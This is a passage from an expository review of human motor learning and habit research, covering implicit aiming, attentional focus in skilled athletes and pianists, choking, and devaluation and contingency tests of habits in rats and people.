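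Hitting the target may still affect recalibration. In *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning*, people ignoring a clamped cursor learned at a different rate if it landed fully inside the target than if it missed or only overlapped the edge. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that errors in the task drive both deliberate strategy and unconscious recalibration, which then compete. But Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants began to recalibrate when they had almost no error at the target, so such errors cannot be the only cause.

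Practice does not make deliberate aiming unnecessary either. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people on five consecutive days and found that the implicit process still levelled off.

### How people find a strategy

Mazzoni and Krakauer gave people the right strategy, but people usually have to find one themselves. Tsay and colleagues divide motor learning into reasoning, refinement and retrieval. Someone learning to ride a bicycle first has to reason out how pushing on the handlebars turns the bike. Refinement then adjusts the timing and force of her pushes, mostly without her knowledge. Later, in a familiar situation, she can retrieve what worked before. The three can happen at the same time, so they are not sequential stages.

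Reasoning is usually conscious, and retrieval can become automatic with practice. Tsay and colleagues still distinguish automatic retrieval from recalibration. A rider with enough time can describe and override a retrieved way of moving, but she can't describe or override recalibration. Retrieval also leaves no aftereffect.

Chen, Abram and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation*, studied reasoning in 415 people online. In the first of three experiments, participants never saw where the cursor went and received only a score from 0 to 100 for how close it had come to the target. They had to find the direction that earned 100 points. The rotation was 30, 60 or 90 degrees, and those who learned eventually corrected for about 28, 54 and 83 degrees. When the researchers asked them to reach straight for the target, the average aftereffect was never much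 more than 2 degrees, which shows that they had learned almost entirely by deliberate re-aiming.

Many participants did not learn at all, including 55% of those with the smallest rotation. Chen and colleagues note that some may not have been paying attention, but we would also expect such failures if people had to work out the answer for themselves. The early reaches of those who succeeded support this explanation, because they clustered around a few directions, including straight at the target and directly away from it, as if people were testing guesses.

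In the other two experiments, some people saw a cursor and others saw a number giving the size and direction of the error. Both kinds of feedback came 0.8 seconds late to prevent recalibration. People learned more slowly from the number, although it contained the same information. When the computer mirror-reversed the feedback instead of rotating it, 54% of those who saw numbers failed to learn, compared with 16% of those who saw the cursor. Conscious strategy is flexible, but it depends on whether people can turn what they know into a direction of movement.

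### Implicit aiming

These findings suggest that people consciously select an action and unconscious processes make sure it comes out as intended. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue that selection also has an unconscious part, which they call implicit aiming.

To find it, they showed the cursor 1.5 seconds after each reach, to prevent recalibration. They also introduced the rotation gradually, by half a degree per reach up to 70 degrees and then back down to 25, so that people would struggle to settle on a deliberate aiming strategy. Participants' hands followed the changing rotation closely. At three points, the researchers removed the cursor and told people to stop using any strategy and move directly to the target. Their hands turned most of the way back, but remained off target by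 10.0 degrees after the rotation had first reached 25, by 13.0 at its peak of 70, and by 13.6 at the end.

The same people had earlier practised with a 70-degree rotation that the researchers introduced all at once and explained. They compensated for it and had almost no aftereffect when told to stop, so they understood the instruction and could drop a strategy they knew about. In a control experiment with clamped feedback that also came 1.5 seconds late, people did not adapt, so recalibration could not explain the aftereffects. Another control ruled out a tendency to repeat recent movements. That tendency should pull reaches to nearby targets towards the practised direction from both sides, but the reaches were all off in the same direction.

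Wang and colleagues propose that the aftereffects come from uncertainty about what is causing the errors. Suppose someone's hand is pointing 70 degrees away from the target by the time the rotation peaks. She thinks 57 of those degrees compensate for the computer's rotation and the other 13 correct a bias in her own movements. When the researchers tell her to stop compensating for the rotation, she drops the 57 degrees but keeps the 13, because as far as she can tell they are part of reaching straight.

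If this is right, what people believe about the source of their errors should change the aftereffect. Wang and colleagues told one group exactly how the rotation would grow and shrink. They told another group that people's sense of where their hand is can drift when they repeat a movement without seeing it. Both groups then practised with the same rotation and did about equally well. Compared with the first experiment, the aftereffect was 6.4 degrees smaller in people who expected a rotation and 9.2 degrees larger in people who expected a drift. If the aftereffect had come from habit or from the reward of hitting the target, what they were told should have made no difference.

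The increase in the aftereffect is harder to interpret than the decrease. People who expected a drift had skipped the practice with the sudden 70-degree rotation, because it might have made them suspect the computer. Without that practice, they may have been less able to tell a strategy from an ordinary reach. The group that expected a rotation had the same practice as people in the first experiment, so its smaller aftereffect is better evidence that beliefs matter.

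Implicit aiming and recalibration also differed when people learned the same thing twice. Wang and colleagues had people start each reach within about a quarter of a second of seeing the target, too soon for deliberate aiming. People whose cursor appeared late learned to compensate for a 30-degree rotation, returned to normal, and learned faster when the rotation came back. People who saw a clamped cursor without a delay adapted less the second time. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether implicit learning is faster or slower the second time, and *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* had reported that implicit and explicit learning change in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues think some of those studies measured implicit aiming and others measured recalibration.

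One-minute breaks supported the same conclusion. People with delayed feedback lost 6.8 degrees of their adjustment after the first break but only about 2 after later ones, while people with clamped feedback lost about 4 degrees every time. A fading memory would explain the constant loss, but the shrinking loss makes more sense if a break leaves people unsure whether the rotation still applies, and more practice makes them surer. A model in which people infer which situation they are in predicts both this pattern and the faster relearning. However, it also predicts almost no aftereffect from a gradual rotation, the opposite of what the first experiment found, so it does not yet explain all of implicit aiming.

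Wang and colleagues have two replies to the possible objection that people had simply failed to switch off a conscious strategy. The better one is that changing only the explanation altered the aftereffect. The other is that the same people switched off a 70-degree strategy within one reach, but it may be easier to stop doing something definite than to undo an adjustment that has been changing for a hundred reaches.

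Wang and colleagues call learning implicit if it persists after they tell people to reach straight for the target. This test shows that people could not remove the learning on request, but it doesn't show what they were aware of while they were learning. Wang and colleagues leave open whether implicit and explicit aiming build up separately. People might instead have a single aiming process, which they divide into "the rotation" and "me" only when someone asks them to stop. In that case, a person might have been aware of where she was aiming all along and wrong only about why.

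On either reading, the distinction between selecting an action and executing it does not match the distinction between conscious and unconscious processes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a baseball pitcher who chooses a pitch using what he knows about the batter's weaknesses. His past encounters with that batter may also alter the choice without his noticing.

The experiments do not show that people select their goals unconsciously. Everyone who showed implicit aiming was trying to hit the target with the cursor, because the researchers had asked them to. When people saw the delayed cursor but were told to ignore it, they did not adapt. Recalibration continued whether or not it helped people achieve their goal, but implicit aiming seems to have depended on their trying to hit the target with the cursor.

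## Whether skilled performers consciously control the details

People in the cursor experiments faced an unfamiliar task, so they understandably thought about where to aim. A concert pianist, however, has practised her movements for years. Suppose she is playing a familiar piece on an unfamiliar piano, hears the bass drowning out the melody, and lightens her left hand in the middle of a phrase. On the goals-only view, she consciously chooses the sound she wants and automatic processes adjust her fingers. But she might also be able to consciously control some of her finger movements, though trying to do so might make her play worse.

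### Attention to technique in experts and novices

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues had 21 experienced golfers putt a ball towards a square of tape 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. For 20 putts, the golfers listened to a series of tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. For another 20, they monitored their swing and said "stop" at the moment the club finished its follow-through. The ball stopped an average of 13.7 cm from the target when they listened for tones and 19.4 cm away when they monitored the swing. In earlier practice putts with no second task, the average was 15.1 cm, which was not reliably different from the result with tones.

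The golfers performed worse when they attended to their technique, but not when they were distracted. The usual explanation is that beginners hold the steps of a movement in working memory and attend to them one by one, while practice combines the steps into a procedure that runs without attention. Attending to a step breaks the procedure up again, which slows it down and makes errors more likely.

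If this is right, attention should help people whose movements are not yet automatic. Beilock and colleagues tested ten experienced and ten novice soccer players, all right-footed, who dribbled a ball around six cones using only one foot. They either listened for a spoken word or kept track of which side of the foot was touching the ball. Their average times, in seconds, were:

| | Listening for a word | Attending to the foot |
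|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.55 | 8.38 |
| Experienced, left foot | 8.21 | 7.01 |
| Novice, right foot | 9.70 | 8.81 |
| Novice, left foot | 10.47 | 9.30 |

Attention slowed the experienced players' right foot but sped up their left. The effect therefore seems to depend on how well someone has practised a particular movement rather than on their general expertise. However, the groups were small, and each player made only two runs in each condition.

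The golfers only had to monitor their swing, not change it, and the part of the swing they monitored came after the ball had left the club. A later experiment partly addressed this. Eighteen expert golfers tried to keep the club head straight, which matters for a good putt, and said "straight" as they hit the ball. They still putted less accurately than when they listened for tones or had no second task, while 18 novices did better with this instruction than with the tones. In another experiment, experienced golfers putted more accurately when they had to hit the ball within three seconds of taking their stance than when they could take as long as they liked, while novices putted more accurately without the time limit.

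These results suggest that conscious attention can reach the details of a skilled movement, since it is otherwise hard to see how it made the movement worse. *From attentional control to attentional spillover* (2012) gives some idea of what goes wrong. In this study, expert golfers had to judge where in the swing they heard a sound. As their accuracy fell, the length of their downswing became less closely related to the distance of the putt.

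### Choking under pressure

Choking means performing worse than usual because the stakes are high. ASU News' *To hit or not be hit, that is the question* reports that Rob Gray, who studies baseball players in a batting simulator, thinks one of its main causes is that experts consciously attend to their movements to try to ensure success. In an experiment published in 2004, he had expert batters judge which way the bat was moving when they heard a tone. Under pressure, they batted worse but judged the bat's movement more accurately, which suggests that they were paying more attention to their swing.

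DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) describe a competing explanation, in which pressure distracts people from the task by making them worry. The golfers who listened for tones putted no worse, which seems to count against this explanation. But worries may be much harder to ignore than tones.

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, dispute the common conclusion that choking results from attention to automatic movements. Laboratory findings about instructed attention do not by themselves establish what happens in competition. An expert who has just missed an easy shot may attend to her technique because something has already gone wrong, in which case attention would be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

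### Typists who do not know what their hands are doing

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found that attention can similarly disrupt typing. In 2009, they had skilled typists type whole words or only the letters that belonged to one hand. Typing only one hand's letters made them much slower and less accurate. They slowed down even when there were no letters to leave out, so the difficulty was not just holding back keystrokes. When colours marked the same letters, the typists could pick them out without this disruption.

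Logan and Crump explain this with two loops of control. An outer loop selects the word to type and checks the result on the screen. An inner loop turns the word into keystrokes and checks the fingers. The outer loop has no information about which hand types which letter, so a typist who needs to know must slow down to watch the inner loop's output.

In 2010, they tested whether the loops check for errors separately. The computer secretly corrected some of the typists' mistakes and added mistakes to words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the added mistakes. But their fingers slowed down after real mistakes and not after added ones. Like the unnoticed corrections described earlier, this is good evidence for the goals-only view, at least for a skill in which the choice of finger rarely matters to the person.

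### Attending to the effect instead of the body

In 1998, the movement scientist Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues reported that people learn better when they attend to the effects of their movements (an external focus) than when they attend to their bodies (an internal focus). Learners who focused on the wheels of a ski simulator, or on markers on a balance platform, improved more than those who focused on their feet. *Effects of internal and external attentional focus on dart-throwing performance* describes the "constrained action hypothesis" as the most influential explanation. According to this hypothesis, an internal focus leads people to control their movements consciously, which disrupts automatic regulation. The finding also fits ideomotor theory, on which people need to think only of a movement's effect.

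External and internal focus do not correspond exactly to goals and means. A golf club is outside the body, but swinging it well is only a means to moving the ball. The golfers who said "stop" were attending to the club, an external focus, and doing so made them perform worse.

*Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007) compared how well players batted when they attended to their hands, the bat, the ball leaving the bat, or irrelevant tones. Highly skilled players did best when they attended to the outcome of the swing, the ball leaving the bat, and worst when they attended to their hands. Less skilled players did better when they attended to their hands or the bat than when they attended to the ball or the tones.

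A large review, *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, 2021), seemed to settle the matter in favour of an external focus. It combined 73 studies of performance, with 1,824 participants, and 40 studies of learning, with 1,274. The advantage of an external focus, measured as g (the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.26 for immediate performance and 0.58 for retention, which is how well people perform some time after practice.

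These averages are only reliable if the published studies represent all the studies that researchers carried out. Suppose that focus makes no difference, and that many teams each compare two groups of 20 people. Chance differences reach statistical significance only if g is at least about 0.64. If journals publish mostly significant results in favour of an external focus, readers will see a large benefit that does not exist. With 100 people in each group, a g of about 0.28 is enough, so selective publication exaggerates the effect less in large studies. One method of correcting for it fits a line through the results:

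g = μ + β × SE

Here SE is a study's standard error, which is larger for smaller studies, and β measures how much the reported effect grows with SE. μ is the estimate of the true average effect, which is the effect expected in a study so large that its standard error is zero.

McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, applied this method to Chua's data, along with other methods that assumed different kinds of selection. They combined 36 models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The estimated advantage of an external focus fell from 0.26 to 0.01 for performance and from 0.58 to 0.15 for retention. The reported reduction in muscle activity shrank from 0.83 to 0.06.

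Chua concluded that selective publication could not explain away the benefit, because the nonsignificant results still favoured an external focus on average. McKay and colleagues reply that this reasoning depends on all nonsignificant results being equally likely to go unpublished. If researchers were more willing to publish results that narrowly missed significance than results that favoured an internal focus, the published nonsignificant results would also be biased.

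The reanalysis provides stronger evidence about performance than about learning. For performance, the data were nearly six times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one, and the 95% credible interval for g ran from 0 to 0.17. For retention, the data were only 1.3 times as likely if there was no average effect, and the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.74, so a substantial benefit remains possible. The correction for selective publication may also remove too much, because small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as closer supervision of the participants.

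Focus could also matter in particular situations even if its average effect is near zero. McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effects on performance varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If these effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.8 and 0.8, which would mean large benefits in some situations and equally large harms in others. Some of this variation may instead reflect differences in method. *Manipulation checks in focus of attention research* (2025) reports that 53% of 78 recent protocols did not check whether people focused as instructed.

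Later research has not restored the old consensus. *The farther, the better?* combines eleven studies and finds an advantage for attending to a distant effect over attending to the body, with an effect size of 0.59. It found no significant sign of publication bias in that comparison, but a test on eleven studies can easily miss such bias. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues failed to replicate a study in which an external focus had helped runners, according to FORRT's *Further Evidence for an External Focus of Attention in Running*. In *A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers*, skilled young skiers were equally fast whether they used an external focus, an internal focus or neither.

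The content of an instruction may matter more than whether it concerns the body. In a dissertation at the University of Minnesota, Benoit had a professional golf teacher choose the instructions, and people putted better with the instruction about the body. An earlier, similar study had used a body instruction that golf teachers rarely give. If a pianist plays badly when told to think about her fingers, the cause may be that thinking about them is harmful, or that the instruction gave her nothing useful to think about.

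### How much thought skilled action needs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts absorbed in a familiar activity need not think about the details or represent a goal. Beginners follow rules, but experts respond directly to what the situation calls for. In Dreyfus's account, a pianist responds to a loud bass by playing it more softly without forming a plan, much as someone standing too close to a painting steps back. Dreyfus described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master.

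Kaplan's game suggests that experts can do without step-by-step reasoning. But he knew he was trying to win, so the game does not show that experts can do without a goal. The pianist's adjustment is also hard to explain without a goal, because the bass is too loud only in relation to how she wants the piece to sound. Dreyfus could reply that practice has shaped her hearing, so she no longer needs a separate thought about the sound she wants. That is plausible for a habitual adjustment, but less so if she decides on the spot to try a new interpretation.

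David Papineau thinks that performers need to keep a goal in mind but leave the movement to the body. A cricketer facing a fast ball has about half a second, too little time to deliberate about the stroke. Yet batters decide in advance whether to play cautiously or aggressively, and this changes how they react to the same ball. Papineau therefore distinguishes choking, when players stop concentrating on what they meant to do, from the "yips", when thinking about the parts of a well-practised movement makes them suddenly unable to perform it.

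Applied to sport, the goals-only view explains why expert golfers performed worse when they attended to their swing but not when they listened for tones. On this view, a pianist should concentrate on the balance of melody and bass without consciously controlling her fingers. However, that advice will not help if the movement she has practised no longer produces the sound she wants.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about the details of their movements and perform better for it, as many of them report. She also objects that experiments put little at stake and ask experts to attend to things they would normally ignore. The golfers who tried to keep the club straight were at least attending to something relevant, although saying a word at impact is still artificial.

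Montero's best argument is that an expert who never notices what her body is doing will find it hard to correct a fault. Toner and Moran (2016), in *On the importance of critical thinking*, similarly argue that elite athletes must alternate between an external and an internal focus to keep improving. An internal focus may still hurt performance at first, as when a golfer putts worse on the day she changes her swing and better a month later. Experts' own reports are weaker evidence, because a pianist may notice that her left hand has become lighter and believe she consciously lightened it when an automatic process made the change.

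Ellen Fridland rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that movements are unintelligent if nobody thinks about them. Expert pianists differ from novices largely in how finely they vary timing and force, and they develop this control by practising with particular aims in mind. The force of each finger also changes to suit the sound the pianist wants. Fridland concludes that the details of skilled movement are intelligently controlled, even when they are automatic. If she is right, an expert can control the means very well without doing so consciously.

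That raises the question of whether an automatic movement is something the pianist does or merely something that happens in her body. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu notes that three plausible claims together seem to rule out action: nearly everything people do is partly automatic, action requires control, and whatever is automatic is not controlled. He responds by applying "automatic" and "controlled" to particular features of an action. A pianist may practise a difficult arpeggio until her left hand plays it automatically, so that she can attend to her right. Playing the passage is still her action because she controls which piece she plays and how the melody sounds, even though the exact movements of her left hand are automatic.

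Christensen and colleagues propose "meshed control", in which conscious thought and automatic processes work together throughout a performance. Thought mostly handles strategy and automatic processes mostly handle execution, but thought takes on more of the execution when the situation is difficult. A pianist may be free to think only about the shape of a phrase when she plays her own piano, but may have to think about the weight of her left arm when she plays one with a heavy bass.

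Another golf experiment supports the idea that the boundary shifts. With a normal putter, experienced golfers remembered little about individual putts and could do a second task without putting less accurately. With an oddly shaped and weighted putter, they remembered much more, and the second task made them less accurate. They seem to have started attending to the movement again when their usual way of making it stopped working. Like the soccer players' results with their left feet, this suggests conscious control of details is most useful where practice has not yet made it unnecessary.

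Papineau could accept that performers sometimes need to think about a smaller part of the movement, but he would expect this to disrupt a part they have already mastered. On the meshed account, a well-chosen adjustment need not disrupt it. The golf and batting experiments can't be used to decide between these views, because the researchers chose what the experts attended to. In a better test, pianists would choose a detail to change in the middle of a piece, and researchers would measure whether it changed as the pianists intended and whether the rest of their playing suffered.

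## Habits: actions that can run without the current goal

A pianist may move her fingers automatically, but she does so to play a piece she has chosen. Practice can also separate an action from its goal, so that a person performs it even when she no longer wants the result. Suppose the woman who fetches coffee gives up coffee, then finds herself in front of the machine the next morning. An automatic process seems to have carried out a goal she had dropped, which does not fit the goals-only view.

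However, she may have gone to the kitchen for company, or forgotten what the doctor told her. To show that an action is a habit, researchers have to rule out that it serves a goal they have overlooked, and this has proved very difficult in people.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have two standard tests for habits, both from research on rats. In one, outcome devaluation, an animal learns to do something for a reward, and the experimenters then make the reward unattractive. If the animal was acting to get the reward, it should now perform the action less.

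*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes an early version of the devaluation test. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and also received a second kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving any food, the group with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the other group.

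Withholding food during the test is essential because, if pressing had kept producing the unpleasant food, the rats could have learned to stop from each bad mouthful, as a model-free learner would. To press less without tasting the food again, a rat has to connect the lever with that food and the food with its new, lower worth. The free food was a control. Both groups had acquired an aversion to a food, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference between them. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

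In 1982, Adams reported that the effect of devaluation depended on practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. This became the classic evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit. However, experience can quickly override even these habits. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that when pressing does deliver the devalued food, overtrained rats stop about as fast as rats with less training.

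Long training does not always produce habits, even in rats. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment by Thrailkill and colleagues in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone was playing. Such an obvious trigger should favour a habit, but the rats still pressed less once the food had been devalued, whether they had trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions.

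Long training can also keep an animal responding for a different reason. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were no longer hungry. After long training, the rats kept pressing even if they had eaten the food while not hungry before the test. The cause was how often they had eaten the food while hungry, not how often they had pressed for it. When the experimenters let overtrained rats eat more of the food while not hungry, they pressed less. These rats seem to have needed more experience to learn that the food was now worth less to them.

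In *A theory of actions and habits*, Pérez and Dickinson propose an explanation for why practice matters. In their theory, two systems add together to determine how strongly an animal responds. The goal-directed system depends on the correlation between how fast the animal responds and how often reward comes, while the habit system depends on reward following closely after a response. An animal that has settled into pressing a lever at a steady rate has little chance to notice that pressing faster or slower changes how often reward comes, so its goal-directed system could weaken even though pressing still produces reward.

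### Contingency degradation

The other test leaves the worth of the reward alone and changes whether the action produces it. Researchers measure this link, the contingency, as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose that in each second, a rat gets food with a probability of 0.6 if it presses and gets none if it doesn't. ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is then 0.6. If the experimenters now also give food with a probability of 0.6 in seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that is sensitive to the effect of its pressing should slow down, while one that presses only because food has tended to follow should carry on. Experiments suggest that long training makes rats less able to adapt to this change, although not all experiments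 show this.

Balleine and Dezfouli count an action as goal-directed only if it passes both tests, but they warn that an action that fails is not necessarily a habit. An animal will also fail if it is confused, has forgotten which action leads to which outcome, or cannot combine what it knows with what it wants. Inferring a habit is also a statistical problem, because researchers rely on finding no difference between two groups, and an experiment can fail to find a difference for many reasons.

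### What a habit might be

On the oldest account, a habit is a link from a stimulus to a response. Reward strengthens the link but is not part of it. The sight of the kitchen makes the woman walk to the machine, and because nothing in the link represents coffee, the link stays intact when she gives up coffee. If this is right, the habit has replaced the goal at that point in the chain, and she is not walking to the machine to get anything.

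*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* compares this with the reinforcement learning account, in which a habit rests on the model-free value of an action. This account also explains why habits survive devaluation, because a stored value changes only with new experience. But in this account, the woman is drawn to the machine because going there has been rewarding, although the stored value doesn't record whether the reward was the caffeine or the company. A general estimate of reward has replaced the specific goal, so what she wants still shapes her habits, but with a delay.

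In 2019, Kevin Miller and colleagues proposed that habits do not depend on value at all, only on repetition. In a simple version, each action has a habit strength, H, for each situation:

H ← H + 0.1(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the person performed the action in that situation and 0 if she did something else. Ten coffees in a row raise H from 0 to 0.65, however they taste. On Miller's account, the five cups of spoiled coffee that made the model-free learner switch to tea would instead have strengthened the habit of drinking coffee. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's "law of exercise", which said that people tend to repeat what they have done regardless of reward. On this account, goals matter because they get a person to start repeating an action, and the habit can then keep her doing it after her original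 reason has gone.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response independently of how much they gained from it. Responses that people had made more often became stronger habits. This kind of habit was largely unrelated to the kind that value-based tests measure, so researchers may be using "habit" for two different things.

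Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) argue in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* that habits are sequences of actions that a goal-directed process selects as a unit. In their example, someone decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The decision sets off a routine in which she walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses without evaluating each step. She makes another decision only when she has to choose from the menu. If she is visiting a country where cars come from the right, she may look the wrong way even though she wants to cross safely. Here the habit has taken over only the steps towards the goal.

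Dezfouli and Balleine looked for such sequences in a version of the spaceship game with slot machines in place of planets. Fifteen people pressed one of two keys to get to a machine, then one of the same two keys to play it. Researchers had treated repeating the first choice after an unusual trip and a win as a sign of model-free control. But people might instead be repeating the whole pair of key presses that had won.

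Dezfouli and Balleine examined trials on which people reached a different machine from the one they had reached on the previous trial. If people had won on the previous trial and then repeated their first key press, they also tended to repeat the second. They did not tend to repeat it if they had changed their first press, so they had not simply come to prefer the second key. In a later version of the task, people took less than 379 milliseconds to make the second press when it completed a sequence and more than 437 milliseconds when it did not. They seem to have chosen both presses at the start, in order to win money, and ignored which machine the first press led to.

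It is less clear that sequences can explain why overtrained rats keep pressing for food they dislike, since the food is the result of the whole sequence. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that the rats combine pressing the lever, going to the food tray and returning to the lever into one sequence, so the food arrives in the middle and the rats don't evaluate it. Ostlund and colleagues found some evidence for this, as devaluation had less effect on presses followed by a visit to the tray than on presses alone. But if researchers can decide where a sequence ends only after seeing which outcomes the rat ignores, the account can fit almost any result.

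A fluent sequence can also remain sensitive to its goal. Delamater reports in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* that, on an overall measure, rats trained on a sequence for 60 days were just as goal-directed as rats trained for 20.

Triggers and goals can also jointly produce a single action. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that learned two actions in strict alternation, each for its own food. After the rats had stopped responding, the experimenters gave them one of the foods for free. The rats then performed the action that used to come next, rather than the one that had earned that food. Devaluing the free food made no difference, so the food was acting as a trigger. But when the experimenters devalued the food that the triggered action earned, the rats performed that action less vigorously. The free food prompted the action, and the value of the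 action's outcome affected whether the rats carried it out.

### Looking for habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have shown that people form habits as rats do. Participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, which they would receive at the end. One group practised for a day and another for three days. Participants then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. When tested again, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

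Nobody has managed to repeat this result. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory, two of them using a task very similar to Tricomi's. Pool and colleagues later ran a study at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in a brain scanner. Both found no effect of extra training, but most participants had barely adjusted to the devaluation even after one day of training. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits so effectively that a second and third day add nothing.

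*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that these participants had no habit, because they still wanted the snack, knowing they could save it for later. In an earlier study, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, presumably for the same reason.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money to devalue a reward more thoroughly. Their 107 students earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added to their pay. After one or three days of practice, the researchers told them that one of the two pictures would now reduce their pay. Both groups then pressed much less for that picture. A statistical analysis sorted the students into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 still adjusted to some extent. Of the students with three days of practice, 77% adjusted strongly,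 compared with only 56% of those with one day. If practice had been creating habits, the three-day group should have had the smaller share of strong adjusters.

Students who rated the devalued treasure as more pleasant before the test adjusted their behaviour less during it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern for snacks when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera. The correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.32, so a lingering desire for the reward explains some of the apparent habits but not most of the variation between people.

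Some of the remaining variation may come from the way researchers calculated the scores. They took the change in the rate of pressing for the reward that kept its value and subtracted the change for the devalued one. Someone who pressed three times a second for each, then stopped only for the devalued one, would score 0 − (−3) = 3. Someone who pressed once every five seconds and stopped just as completely would score only 0.2. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the analysis had classed some participants as insensitive to the devalued treasure's value even though they never pressed for it during the test.

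One weakness of the study is that it had no group that ate to satiation, so it differs from the earlier experiments in both the reward and how participants learned that it had lost its value. An explicit message may encourage people to think about what they are doing more than a full stomach does. However, the strength of the devaluation also seems to matter in other tasks. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, review experiments in which cues prompt people to act. They conclude that weak devaluation, such as satiation, leaves the prompted actions intact but strong devaluation disrupts them, which should not happen if the actions are truly independent of their outcomes.

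Contingency degradation has been no more successful at revealing habits in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, each lasting three days. People saw a shape and could press a key once a second. During training, pressing earned coins with a probability of 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing. One shape appeared in about four times as many training blocks as another. In the test, the probability of coins without a press rose to 0.9, so pressing now lowered the chance of coins by 0.3 (ΔP = −0.3). Over a two-minute block, pressing every second would earn 72 rewards on average, and never pressing would earn 108.

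The table gives the average share of seconds in which people pressed.

| | People | Less-trained shape, training | Less-trained shape, test | Overtrained shape, training | Overtrained shape, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50 | 88% | 36% | 90% | 38% |
| Experiment 2 | 57 | 88% | 63% | 92% | 62% |
| Experiment 3 | 147 | 91% | 38% | 91% | 40% |

People cut back about equally for both shapes. Molinero and colleagues found a hint of a habit in the first experiment when they considered only each person's first test block. They designed the third experiment to be large enough to confirm it, but it did not reappear.

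Many people kept pressing, especially in the second experiment. After each block, participants rated how much their pressing had produced or prevented the coins, and those who persisted tended to still think that pressing helped. Their error was goal-directed, because they were pursuing the coins on a mistaken belief. A researcher who saw only the key presses might have called it a habit.

### Habits under time pressure

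People in these experiments had plenty of time to override a habit. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues limited that time. Participants learned which of four responses went with each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. The researchers then switched the correct responses for two of the stimuli and controlled how long participants had to prepare each response. As Molinero and colleagues report, people made more errors from habit when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare. Those with four days of practice made more of these errors than those with one session, but this difference disappeared when participants had longer to prepare.

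This is the best evidence that practice creates habits in people, but it concerns means more than goals. Participants wanted to respond correctly throughout. After the researchers changed which response was correct, participants sometimes used a means that no longer worked. In a study by Luque and colleagues, the outcome itself lost its value. After three days of practice, participants still chose the right response within half a second, but interference from the old response slowed the switch more than it did after less practice.

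Hardwick's task also required people to replace one response with another, while the contingency test and Tricomi's task only required them to withhold a response. Du and Haith found that choosing which response to make becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond at all. This may partly explain why the rat tests have been so unsuccessful with people.

*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) measured habits and goals at the same time. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target's position on a screen. In half of the blocks, the positions followed a repeating sequence of twelve, which the researchers did not mention. On 15% of trials, people could choose between two targets, one in a position that paid off 80% of the time and the other in a position that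 paid off 20% of the time. They knew which positions were better. The next step of the sequence sometimes led to the better target and sometimes to the worse one.

People chose the better target on 85% of these trials. They chose it more often than in randomly ordered blocks when the sequence led to it, and less often when the sequence led to the other target. A model in which habits grow through repetition fitted the choices best. In this model, the pull towards a key is the proportion of times the person has pressed it after the same two presses she has just made. If she has just pressed "left, right" and has followed that pair with "left" 90 times out of 100, the pull towards "left" is 0.9.

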